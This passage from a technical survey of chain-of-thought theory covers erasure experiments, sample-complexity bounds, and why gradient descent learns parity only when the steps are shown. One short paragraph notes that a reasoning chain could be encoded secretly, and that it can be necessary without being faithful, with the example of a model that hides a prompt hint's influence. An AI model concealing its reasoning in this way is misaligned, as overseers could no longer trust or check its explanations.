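He and colleagues trained small transformers on word problems with 8 to 128 elements. On A5, models that wrote out every running product were always correct. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71% to 80% on 32 elements with their chains and no better than chance without them.

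Models that answered in one pass had the running product as a training label at every position, but still failed on long inputs. Models with two layers could track about 8 elements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

Another experiment shortened the chain by keeping only every kth product. Four-layer models then failed completely, even when they had to combine only two elements per step. The theorems don't explain this, since four layers can track 30 elements in one pass. Xu and Sato's models also solved a similar 64-element problem with 32 tokens. The failure probably comes from how the models were trained, not from a limit on what they can compute.

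Erasing a chain can also hurt on tasks that don't need one. Small models that had learned to add modulo 60 with a chain fell to chance without it, though other models learned to do the same task in one pass. The same happened in larger models. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of A5 problems with four elements when it could reason and 1% when filler replaced its reasoning, and on addition modulo 60 the figures were 60% and 1%. The researchers had expected almost no loss on addition because its ceiling is 1, but the theorem only limits how well a model can do without its chain and doesn't guarantee that the model will reach that limit.

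### Erasing and shuffling on mathematics benchmarks

The same caution applies to MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition problems whose ceilings are unknown. He and colleagues let open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their reasoning, then altered it and made the models answer immediately. Erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, though the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. For Qwen3-32B, the only model tested on AIME, it lowered accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems.

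These losses show that the models relied on their chains, but not that the problems require one, because a model trained differently might solve more of them in a single pass. In a separate test of counting marked items, a task in TC0, erasing the chain reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 97% to 17%.

Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Locality implies that the answer was still easy to read from the shuffled sentences, probably because one of them stated it. Results from shortened chains fit this explanation. Given the first half of the chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, and that half already contained the correct answer for 38% of them.

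Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing them. He and colleagues show that such a drop is evidence only of how the final pass reads the chain, not of whether the order carried essential information. They built two models that write identical chains ending in many copies of the answer. One outputs the most frequent token in the chain, so its accuracy remains perfect after shuffling. The other first checks that the chain has the right format, so shuffling reduces its accuracy to chance.

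The theorems also don't require a chain to be understandable to people. Running products written in a secret code would carry the same information as ordinary ones, and a model that had learned the code could use them just as well. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) explores a similar idea with "abstract" tokens, which serve as a reasoning trace but are not human language. Unlike dots, these tokens can function as a chain if the model chooses each one based on the question and its earlier results.

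A chain is *faithful* if it reports what actually led to the answer. A chain can be necessary without being faithful. For example, a model might need to write out a long calculation to get the right answer, but never mention that a hint in the prompt influenced which method it chose.

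## How much easier is learning when the steps are shown?

A model can use written steps only if it has learned to write the right ones. The most direct way to teach it is to include the steps in the training examples. To measure how much this helps, theorists study an ideal learner that is given a class of possible rules and can pick any rule in the class that fits its data. They leave aside how gradient descent would find that rule.

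### What very simple predictors can learn from chains

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that with such examples even linear predictors are enough. A linear predictor multiplies each earlier bit by a weight, adds up the results, and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In a single step, it can't even compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. With one intermediate token h, it can:

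h = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2h ≥ 1, otherwise 0

If both inputs are 1, then h is 1, the second total is 0 and the answer is 0. If only one input is 1, then h is 0, the second total is 1 and the answer is 1. The predictor has to turn each total into a definite 0 or 1, because a series of purely linear steps would amount to one linear step.

A linear predictor can evaluate any circuit of T threshold gates by generating a chain of T tokens, and polynomial-size threshold circuits can simulate any polynomial-time program. Learning each step is an ordinary linear classification problem, for which fast algorithms exist. So linear predictors trained on suitable chains can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function.

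However, someone has to supply the chains. The training data in the theorem comes from a predictor that already carries out the program, so whoever produces the data has already found the algorithm. Malach proposed measuring this requirement by *length complexity*, the smallest number of tokens with which a given type of predictor can compute every function in a given class.

To compute the parity of n bits, linear predictors need only about log₂ n tokens, because they can write the number of 1s in binary. For example, the string 1,0,1,1,0,0,1,0 has four 1s. The predictor tests whether the count is at least 8 (no) and then 4 (yes). It subtracts 4 and tests whether the remainder is at least 2 (no) and then 1 (no). The resulting chain is 0,1,0,0, and its last digit is the parity.

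Shorter chains can make each step harder to learn. Suppose each token is the parity of up to k earlier tokens, so that a chain for n bits takes about n/k tokens. Computing the parity of 64 bits takes 63 tokens if they are combined in pairs and nine if they are combined in groups of eight. But a learner that doesn't know which bits belong together has to consider 2,016 possible pairs for the first token with the longer chain, and about 4.4 billion possible groups of eight with the shorter one.

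Malach trained an attention-free network with 775 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of the products exactly right, the same as Goat, a fine-tuned transformer with 7 billion parameters. The comparison shows how much good chains can help, but it doesn't show that attention is useless, because the smaller network had more detailed chains than Goat and special tokens for pairs of digits.

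Malach's theory allows a different predictor at every step, so learning takes many examples. The simplest way to guarantee that a chain of 1,000 tokens contains a mistake at most 1% of the time is to require that each predictor err at most 0.001% of the time. The number of examples then grows in proportion to the chain's length, T. A language model, in contrast, uses the same weights at every step.

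### Two kinds of supervision

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has to find a single rule that produces every token of the chain. It compares two kinds of training data. *End-to-end supervision* provides inputs and final answers, while *chain-of-thought supervision* also provides every token in between. For the parity of 1,0,1, an end-to-end example is "101, answer 0", and a chain example is "101, then 1,1,0". In both cases, the learner is judged only on its final answers to new inputs.

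The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its class of rules is. The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer 1 when a number is at least some cut-off have VC dimension 1. They can give the number 5 either label, since a cut-off of 4 gives 1 and a cut-off of 6 gives 0. But for any two numbers, no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger. Rules that answer 1 inside some interval have VC dimension 2, because they can label two numbers in all four ways but can't label three increasing numbers 1, 0, 1.

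For ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number needed is, up to a constant factor,

(VC + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If a class can label a set of inputs in every possible way, the labels of some of them provide no information about the others, so the learner has to see most of them.

End-to-end learning is ordinary learning, so the formula still applies, but it uses the VC dimension of the whole T-step task. This VC dimension can be much larger than that of the rule that writes one token.

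### One chain as many examples

Joshi and colleagues start from the fact that a chain of T tokens contains T examples of next-token prediction. In the chain for 1,0,1, the three examples are 1 after 101, 1 after 1011, and 0 after 10111. A rule reproduces the chain if and only if it predicts all three tokens correctly. Its predictions after a wrong token don't matter, because the first mistake in any chain follows a correct prefix.

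So m chains give mT prefixes. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension VC can label N inputs in at most (eN/VC)^VC different ways, where e ≈ 2.718 and N ≥ VC. Without a limit on the VC dimension, there could be 2^N ways. The rules can therefore label the mT prefixes in at most (emT/VC)^VC different ways.

Now consider a bad rule, one that gets some token wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. It fits all m training chains with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Leaving aside a technical step, which deals with the fact that the prefixes themselves depend on the random sample, the learner is safe if

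(emT/VC)^VC · e^(−εm) ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (VC · log(emT/VC) + log(1/δ)) / ε

The chain's length appears only inside the logarithm, so the cost grows as VC · log T.

Training data that contain only answers don't show which prefixes the rule generated along the way. Each input could lead to up to 2^T different strings, so the proof has to count labellings of about m · 2^T strings instead of mT. The bound on the number of training examples grows with the logarithm of the number of strings, so it rises to VC · T.

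Some classes really do need that many examples. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, describe a class in which every rule contains a secret sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule writes the next secret bit, and otherwise it writes 0. The VC dimension of this class is only 1. But suppose T is 3 and the secret sequence is 0,0,0 followed by three unknown bits a, b and c:

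| Input | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, a | a |
| 00 | 0, a, b | b |
| 000 | a, b, c | c |

The three answers can be any combination of 0s and 1s, so the three-step task has VC dimension 3. With chains of length T, the VC dimension is T. Each answer reveals one secret bit, while the chain for 000 reveals all three.

### Removing the dependence on length

Joshi and colleagues left open whether the factor log T is necessary with chains. Hanneke and colleagues showed that it isn't. Their learner selects a small part of the training data, from which it can reconstruct a set of rules that vote on each token. The number of examples needed no longer depends on T, but the bound contains a new factor, the *dual VC dimension*. This is the VC dimension with rules and inputs swapped, and it measures how many rules can disagree in every possible way. It can be as large as 2^(VC+1), which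 is 2,048 if VC is 10. For many natural classes, it is about as large as VC itself. If both are about 10, the new bound is better than the old one only for chains longer than about 1,000 tokens, since log₂ 1,000 is also about 10.

When only the answers are shown, they found that the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear. For example, suppose the sequences in the secret-sequence class can have 1s only at certain positions, which may all shift together. The VC dimension of the T-step task is then the largest number of allowed positions in any window of length T. If the allowed positions are the perfect squares, it is about √T, or 31 for T = 1,000. So the number of examples can grow very differently with T even among classes with the same VC dimension of 1. They also prove that no other single number assigned to a class can both identify the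 classes with slower-than-linear growth and give a slower-than-linear bound for each.

Li then found the optimal rate for learning with chains. For binary tokens, learning to reproduce the whole chain takes O((VC + log(1/δ))/ε) examples, the same as learning to predict one token. No method can improve on this in general, since a chain of length one is an ordinary learning problem. The result is surprising because one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong. The same bound holds when chains vary in length and end with a stop token.

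With VC = 10, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bounds give the following numbers, ignoring constants and other logarithms:

| Training data | Growth | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, in the worst case | VC · T / ε | 1,000,000 |
| Chains, with the bound of Joshi and colleagues | VC · log₂ T / ε | 10,000 |
| Chains, with the bound of Li | VC / ε | 1,000 |

Li's learner is far too slow to use because, for every new question, it builds a graph of all the chains that the rules could produce on the training inputs and the new question. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate for binary tokens with *bagging*, a standard method from the 1990s. The learner draws random samples from its training chains, with repetition, and finds a rule that fits each sample. These rules then choose every token by majority vote.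 About log₂(2T/δ) rules are enough, which is 18 for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01.

Voting helps because different rules tend to make their mistakes at different steps. A single rule has to be right at all T steps, and Li shows that for some classes an arbitrary rule that fits the data does need the extra factor of log T. A vote succeeds if most rules are right at each step, even if every rule makes a mistake somewhere. Running 18 models takes a lot of computation, but the learner can use them to write chains for new questions and then train a single model on the results. In the example, about 14,000 extra questions without written solutions would be enough, again ignoring constants.

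These constants are large, however. The one in the bagging proof is at least 87,000, so the guarantee requires roughly 90 million examples rather than 1,000. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for good constants, and the method probably needs far fewer examples in practice. The table is therefore more useful for seeing how the requirements grow than for deciding how much data to collect.

### When the class is finite

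A network that stores its weights in a fixed number of bits can compute only finitely many functions. For a finite class, there is a simpler bound. Let |F| be the number of rules. A rule that gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm). With

m = (log |F| + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, the chance that any such rule fits them all is at most δ. This argument uses only the final answers, so it applies equally to both kinds of supervision, and T doesn't appear. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000,000 settings, so at ε = 0.01 the bound is about 1.1 billion examples, whether the chain has ten tokens or ten million.

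This doesn't contradict the linear growth in the worst case. A task with VC dimension VC · T requires at least 2^(VC · T) different rules, so the class has to grow with T. In the secret-sequence class, longer chains use more secret bits, but a network of fixed size has only a limited number of them.

Joshi and colleagues use the finite bound to show that the number of examples enough to learn a program depends on the program's length, not its running time. A Turing machine with S states and a tape that can contain 0, 1 or a blank has a rule table with 3S entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry is one of 6S combinations of next state, written symbol and move. A machine with ten states therefore has 60^30 possible tables, and about 12,000 examples are enough to learn it at ε = 0.01.

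An ideal learner could work out the machine's table from the answers alone, but only by searching through an enormous number of tables. With chains, every step of the machine reveals one of the table's 30 entries, so the learner can fill them in directly if it can work out which symbol the machine read. That requires looking up the last token that wrote to the current cell, so Joshi and colleagues argue that attention arises naturally in a universal learner of this type. A linear predictor that reads only the last d bits can't do this for computations that need more than d bits of memory.

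The equal bounds for finite classes also don't prove that chains never save examples. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, point out that a rule may usually give the right answer but often write the wrong steps. They define the *chain-of-thought information* I(ε) as the smallest value of

−log P(the rule matches both the correct chain and the correct answer)

among all rules whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. The number of examples needed with chains is then about log |F| / I(ε), instead of log |F| / ε.

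Suppose every bad rule gives a wrong answer on just over 1% of inputs but makes some mistake in the chain on half of all inputs. Then I(0.01) is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples. The steps help much less for k-parity. A wrong set of bits that differs from the right one only in the last bit produces the correct running parities up to that point and the correct answer half the time, so the learner can rule it out no faster with the chain than with the answer alone. That is why, in the earlier example with three secret bits out of 30, the steps reduced the number of examples only from 22 to 17.

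Altabaa and colleagues also calculated this measure for small finite-state machines and for linear predictors applied repeatedly. In simulations, the number of examples needed closely followed the theory. So the value of a chain depends on the task and on the distribution of inputs, and bounds based only on the size of the class may not reflect this.

### Identifying a rule and finding it

For networks with finite precision, the main benefit of chains may be that they save computing time. The clearest case is a linear predictor that reads the last d bits and runs for T steps. Its weights can be any real numbers, but on strings of d bits they produce only 2^O(d²) different rules. An ideal learner that sees only the answers therefore needs at most about d² examples, for any T. Hanneke and colleagues show that about d examples are enough with chains. Joshi and colleagues left open whether the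 learner needs more examples without chains.

With chains, finding the weights is easy. If the last three bits are 1,0,1 and the next token is 1, then the weights satisfy

w₁ + w₃ + b ≥ 0

where b is a constant that sets the threshold. If the next token is 0, the sum must be below zero. A thousand chains of a thousand tokens give a million such inequalities, and linear programming, a standard method, can find weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time.

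A learner that sees only answers can't write down such an inequality for the final token, because most of the preceding bits are hidden steps that depend on the unknown weights. Joshi and colleagues prove that if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no algorithm can in general learn these predictors from answers alone in polynomial time, even if its own predictor can take any form. They show that a linear predictor, applied repeatedly, can imitate any such circuit, so an algorithm that learned the predictors quickly would also learn the circuits quickly.

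Cryptography gives us reason to believe that the circuits are hard to learn, because some of them can decrypt messages. In a public-key system, anyone can produce as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as they like by encrypting their own. If a fast algorithm could learn the decryption circuit from these pairs, anyone could use it to read other people's messages.

The imitation in this proof takes about s^L steps for a circuit with s gates and L layers. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) reduces this to O(s²) steps at any depth. For 100 gates in ten layers, the number falls from more than 10^20 to around 10,000.

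Each new token moves all the earlier ones one place further back, so a weight that connects two gates at one step will multiply some other token at the next. Magen and colleagues solve this problem with *Sidon sets*, sets of numbers in which no two pairs are the same distance apart. The numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 form a Sidon set because their six distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If four gates wrote their values at these positions, a weight for distance 3 could connect only the gates at 2 and 5. A Sidon set of s numbers spans about s² places, which explains the length of the chain. The construction also pads the input in a fixed way that depends only on n and s.

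One linear predictor, with the same weights at every step, can therefore imitate any polynomial-time program, and an algorithm can learn that predictor from complete chains in polynomial time. Malach's version needed a separate predictor for each step. The result also strengthens the case that learning from answers alone is hard, which now follows from the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on them.

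Magen and colleagues trained a single neuron to imitate an image classifier by showing it the values that the classifier's neurons produced, one after another. The neuron agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images. Few real training sets contain such a complete record of a computation. The hardness theorems also cover only the worst case, so a learner might still find a particular useful rule from answers alone.

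### Flawed chains, changing questions and random steps

Most of these bounds assume that one rule in the learner's class produced every training chain without error. A single wrong token may leave no rule that fits the data, so a learner that looks for a perfect fit has no rule to choose. Chains from several sources also break the assumption, since they may solve the same problem in different ways. Hanneke and colleagues note that a theorem can have many valid proofs, but their model accepts only one correct output.

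They also show why the next token has to be learnable. They construct a class with unbounded VC dimension in which all rules agree on the answer when T is even, so the learner needs no examples, but when T is odd, no number of examples is enough, even with chains. More realistically, a student may be able to predict how a long calculation ends but not how a particular teacher will begin it. Trying to reproduce the whole chain is then harder than necessary.

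Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, drop another assumption, that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. In their setting, an adversary chooses the questions one at a time, and the learner answers each before seeing the solution, trying to make few mistakes in total. For the rule that writes one token, the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner is the *Littlestone dimension*. It can be much larger than the VC dimension. For the cut-off rules it is infinite, because the adversary can always choose a number between those already labeled.

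If the learner sees the full chain after each question, the number of mistakes never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, however long the chains are. With answers alone, that number can grow with the chain length T, but at most logarithmically. For linear predictors, the gain is again purely computational. The adversary can force about d² mistakes with either kind of feedback. With chains, a polynomial-time algorithm makes at most O(d² log d) mistakes. Under the same assumption about threshold circuits, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the number of mistakes polynomial with answers alone.

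The bounds so far are all for rules that don't sample their tokens. To show how much sampling can matter, Doron-Arad and colleagues construct two random generators that are easy to learn from single tokens. After an odd number T of steps, however, the generators' answers are so similar that, over about 4^T questions, a learner that sees only answers can make about 2^T more mistakes than one that knows the right generator. The learner makes very few extra mistakes per question on average, but it can go an exponentially long time without knowing which generator is right.

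## Why does gradient descent succeed with steps where it fails without them?

An ideal learner can find 3 secret bits among 30 from about 22 examples because it can test every possible set of bits against the data. Gradient descent adjusts the weights gradually, which works only if the error falls as the weights approach a solution. In k-parity, a guess that uses all but one of the secret bits is no more accurate than a guess that uses none.

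### Why answers alone give no direction

Suppose the secret bits are x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and the answer is their sum modulo 2. The guess x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is right when x₄ is 0 and wrong when x₄ is 1, so on random inputs it is right exactly half the time. Any rule that ignores x₄ is also right half the time, because x₄ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other bits are. Including an extra bit gives the same result, since x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ is right only when x₅ is 0.

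To see what this does to the gradient, write +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. Parity then becomes a product, y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the correlation between a guess and the answer is the average of their product over all inputs. Any bit times itself is 1, so most of the bits cancel:

| Guess | Guess × answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂x₃x₄ | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | x₃x₄ | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | x₄ | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 1 |
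| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | x₅ | 0 |

Now let f be the model's output and w one of its weights. If the error is ½(y − f)², its gradient with respect to w is

average of (f · ∂f/∂w) − average of (y · ∂f/∂w)

Only the second term depends on the secret bits. Like any function of the input bits, ∂f/∂w is a sum of parities, each multiplied by a coefficient. The second term is the coefficient of the target parity. The squares of all the coefficients add up to the average of (∂f/∂w)², so only a few parities can have large coefficients. Averaged over all possible targets, the target's squared coefficient is at most that total divided by the number of targets.

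*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) uses this argument to explain why networks fail to learn random parities. With 32 secret bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible targets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically less than a billionth the size of ∂f/∂w. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers are accurate to about one part in 17 million, so rounding alone could hide that part.

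This is the idea behind Kim and Suzuki's theorem that a learner using slightly inexact gradients, averaged over the training set, cannot find the secret bits in a polynomial number of updates. In the proof, an adversary chooses the errors. Whenever the true gradient is close enough to the average gradient over all possible targets, the adversary can return that average, which contains no information about the secret bits. This strong form of the theorem requires a number of examples exponential in n.

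With polynomially many examples, the guarantee is much weaker. Given n^12 examples, it implies that a learner without steps needs more than about n^(1/4) gradients. For 64 bits, n^12 is more than the number of possible inputs, while n^(1/4) is less than 3, so the theorem describes a trend for long inputs and is of little use at this size. The bound weakens with less data because, in a small sample, a wrong set of bits matches the answer more or less than half the time by chance. These deviations depend on the target, so they can reveal it.

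The argument also concerns averaged gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the argument does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after a small random batch, must fail. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

### Breaking the task into pairs

With steps, the training data for the same four bits contain three 2-parities:

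h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₃ + x₄, answer = h₁ + h₂

A single bit still has no correlation with h₁, so the learner has to find two bits together. But 30 bits form only 435 pairs, compared with 27,405 sets of four. By the same argument as before, the part of the gradient that depends on the target can typically be about 5% of the size of ∂f/∂w for a pair and only 0.6% for a set of four. With 32 secret bits out of 64, there are 2,016 pairs and 1.8 × 10^18 sets of 32.

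When k is a small constant, the number of updates needed without steps is polynomial but still rises steeply. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of n^(k−1) updates on fresh examples. For 64 bits, that is 262,144 updates for a 4-parity and 64 for a 2-parity, ignoring constants.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave the first proof that intermediate steps let a neural network learn a problem it cannot learn without them. The proof covers a recurrent network learning parities of half the input bits. The steps form a tree, with the parities of pairs first, then of groups of four, and so on. During training, the network reads the correct earlier steps instead of its own output, a practice called *teacher forcing*.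 At test time it relies on its own steps, but the probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps.

The bound on the number of updates grows polynomially with sequence length but exponentially with the number of earlier tokens each step depends on. Each step in the tree depends on two tokens, while the direct answer depends on n/2. The same proof covers every problem in P, using one step for each gate of a circuit that solves the problem. The result that parity can't be learned without steps applies only to full gradient descent, because stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from complex, specially designed starting weights.

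Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model. Without intermediate steps, it learned nothing about 32-bit inputs in more than 2 million updates. It learned them easily with steps, and the researchers went up to 256 bits.

### One update for the whole tree

Kim and Suzuki extended the positive result to a transformer with one layer and one attention head, simple enough to follow by hand. The input is n bits, written as +1 and −1, followed by k − 1 empty slots for the parities in the tree. For k = 4, the three slots should hold x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and their product. Attention depends only on position, with one adjustable weight for each pair of a slot and an earlier position.

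The feed-forward network is a fixed function φ with φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1. If a slot divides its attention equally between tokens a and b, their average is 1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ, so

φ((a + b)/2) = ab

The model can therefore combine two bits from the start and only has to learn which two each slot should read.

At first, each slot spreads its attention evenly over the tokens before it, roughly n of them. Their average z is close to 0, where φ(z) is about −1 + cz² for some constant c. Squaring the average multiplies every pair of earlier tokens together. As a result, the gradient for the weight between slot m and position j contains, up to a constant, the term

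(1/n²) × average over the examples of (x_m · x_j · x_i)

for every other earlier position i. Take the slot whose correct value x_m is x₁x₂. If j and i are positions 1 and 2, the product is x₁x₂ · x₁ · x₂, which is 1 in every example. For other pairs of input bits, the product is −1 as often as 1 and averages out. Only the weights for positions 1 and 2 receive a clear signal.

Slightly more than n² examples are enough to keep sampling errors below this signal. Kim and Suzuki then use a learning rate that is also slightly above n², so one update makes the two weights large enough to capture nearly all of the slot's attention. Teacher forcing gives every slot the correct values of the earlier slots, so the same update can train all k − 1 slots.

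### Learning the tree level by level

Without teacher forcing, each slot takes the model's own outputs as input, so early mistakes corrupt the slots above them. An untrained slot averages many random bits, gets a value near 0, and outputs about −1 for every input. A slot that receives only such outputs has nothing to learn from, and the resulting errors can outweigh the useful part of the gradient.

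Kim and Suzuki solve this with a filter. They add unlabeled random bit strings to the data and check the model's outputs for them. If any slot on one level of the tree outputs nearly −1 for all the strings, the filter sets the levels above to zero. The lower levels can then learn without interference from the higher ones, and once they work, the filter stops zeroing the next level. For k = 4, the model learns x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in the first update and their product in the second. In general it needs log₂ k updates, or five for k = 32.

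The proof also requires restricting each slot to reading lower levels of the tree and rounding the weights to whole numbers after every update. Kim and Suzuki compare the filter to the consistency checks that people use with language models, but it tests only whether a slot's outputs vary, not whether they are correct. The training loss still includes the correct value of every step, so the model does not learn from final answers alone.

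They tested four versions on 64-bit inputs with 100,000 examples, using much smaller learning rates than in the proofs. For k = 32, the results were as follows:

| Labels in the loss | What each slot reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The model's own values | No learning |
| Every step and the answer | The model's own values | Steps improved, answer no better than guessing |
| Every step and the answer | Correct values | Solved |
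| Every step and the answer | The model's own values, with the filter | Solved in visible stages |

The first version also ran the transformer 31 times to fill in the slots before answering, so it had as much sequential computation as a chain of thought, but it had no labels for the intermediate values. Replacing the repeated passes with a multilayer transformer did not help either. Success on this task therefore depended on the labels, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments on rearrangements of five objects, where labels without a chain were mostly useless.

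### Few dependencies for attention to find

Wen and colleagues attribute the benefit to what they call sparse dependence, where each token depends on only a few earlier ones. Their chain consists of running parities instead of a tree. Given the current token, a single secret bit determines the next token, and no other input bit is correlated with that next token. The learner therefore has to find one position at a time instead of a pair.

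The one-layer transformer learns this in three phases. First, the feed-forward network learns the correlation between the next token and the right secret bit, while attention is still uniform. This makes the gradient for attention largest at that bit's position, so attention concentrates there in the second phase. In the third, the feed-forward network learns to combine the bit with the current token. Training takes a constant number of updates and about n examples, up to logarithmic factors, when k is slightly smaller than n.

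For training on answers alone, a lower bound on the number of examples follows from limited memory rather than noisy gradients. Gaussian elimination needs few examples because it stores them, about n equations of n bits each. A network that passes over its data only a constant number of times can retain information only in its weights. If training has less than about nk bits of memory, it needs a number of examples exponential in k.

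The experiments used standard GPT-2-style transformers, with fresh examples at every update. Without steps, a model with one layer and one head failed to learn from 100-bit inputs within 10 million examples when k was 4 or more. With steps, it succeeded for every k tested from 20 to 100, and the number of examples required grew roughly in proportion to k. In the trained model, each step attended mainly to the secret bit required for that step.

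Repeating the data can let models learn parity from answers alone. With 20 bits and k = 6, most models did so when they saw the same 10,000 examples 1,000 times. With steps, five passes were enough. A four-layer model also succeeded without steps on 50,000 repeated examples but failed on a million. This fits Kim and Suzuki's point that chance correlations in a small sample can reveal the target, although the experiment does not establish the cause. In the successful run, attention slowly became concentrated while the error hardly changed, until it suddenly dropped.

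Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. When Qwen2-7B read solutions to GSM8K problems, its attention was more concentrated if the solutions included the steps. But the measure uses each attention head's most concentrated position in the text, and a longer text has more positions to choose from, so length alone could explain the difference. A version of the model trained further on mathematics also had more concentrated attention than the original on the same solutions. Length cannot explain that result, but the model's training differed in ways other than the presence of steps.

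### A solution that is easy to knock over

The vanishing-signal argument averages over many possible targets, so it doesn't apply when k = n, where the only target is the parity of all the bits. Transformers still struggle to learn this parity in one pass. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the shape of the error around the solution.

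A function's *average sensitivity* is the number of input bits that change the output when flipped, averaged over all inputs. It is n for full parity, about √n for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. Flipping one bit changes an average over n bits by only 2/n. A transformer needs large weights or strong amplification in its layer normalisation to turn such a small difference into the opposite answer. A small random change to the weights usually disrupts this amplification and removes the sensitivity.

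The theorem concerns *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move by a small random amount. For answers of +1 and −1, a sufficiently wide model and long enough inputs, the sharpness is at least about

average sensitivity / n

however small the random amount is. For full parity this is 1, which is also the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. So a transformer that computes parity perfectly becomes useless on long inputs after a tiny change to its weights. For a k-parity with k = n/2, the limit is ½. If k stays constant as n grows, it is 0, and the theorem gives no reason to expect difficulty.

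With a scratchpad, each step of a running parity depends on just two bits, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with n. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers without steps, sharpness rose steadily between 4 and 30 bits and was orders of magnitude higher than for majority, but with steps it stayed low even at about 300 bits. In one-pass training on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero, which suggests that training had to reach a very narrow minimum.

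The theorem describes solutions but not how training proceeds. It holds in the limit of long inputs. It covers encoders, so it doesn't directly apply to the decoders used in most language models.

### A bound for full parity with steps

The steepness of a solution without steps does not prove that a flatter solution with steps will work on new inputs. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) addresses this with a type of guarantee called a PAC-Bayes bound. Under this bound, a model is likely to have low error on new inputs if its weights are small and its training error stays low when a little random noise is added to them.

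They build a transformer by hand for parities of any size and calculate the size and sharpness of its weights. They then consider an idealised learner that fits the training data with weights no larger or more fragile than these. For the parity of n bits, their bounds on its error have the form

with steps: 4n · e^A · e^(−B)

without steps: 4 · e^(nA) · e^(−B)

where A measures the size and fragility of the weights for a 2-parity, and B grows with the number of examples. The length multiplies the first bound but appears in the exponent of the second. If A were 1 and n were 20, the factors n · e^A and e^(nA) would be about 54 and 485 million.

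The first bound grows in proportion to the length only if one ignores the terms in A that depend on n. Both bounds are upper limits, so a larger one for the one-pass model does not prove that its error is higher.

The main assumption is that training finds a solution at least as flat and small as the hand-built one. Lintilhac and Shaikh checked this on 20-bit functions made of parities of up to five bits. The trained models' weights were roughly 100 times smaller and less sharp by these measures than the hand-built solution's. Training did not converge on larger parities, so the check does not cover computing the parity of a long string in one pass.

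They also identify what earlier explanations of the benefit left unproved. Hahn and Rofin show that the landscape is steep without steps but do not prove that steps make learning easier. Kim and Suzuki prove that steps help with subsets of the bits, but not with full parity. A third explanation, based on how many tokens a learner must read together to gain any information, is still a conjecture in its general form. The new bound covers full parity with steps, but only for the idealised learner, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent will find the solution.

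### How far the proofs reach

The training proofs of Kim and Suzuki and of Wen and colleagues both concern one-layer transformers with much of the solution built in. Kim and Suzuki's feed-forward function already computes 2-parities, and the version with the filter must also be given the tree level of each slot. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tree isn't essential. Its one-layer model learns from running parities, using n updates and n³ examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. But the model has no softmax, its fixed feed-forward function can turn a count of any size into a parity, and its starting weights already direct each step to the previous one.

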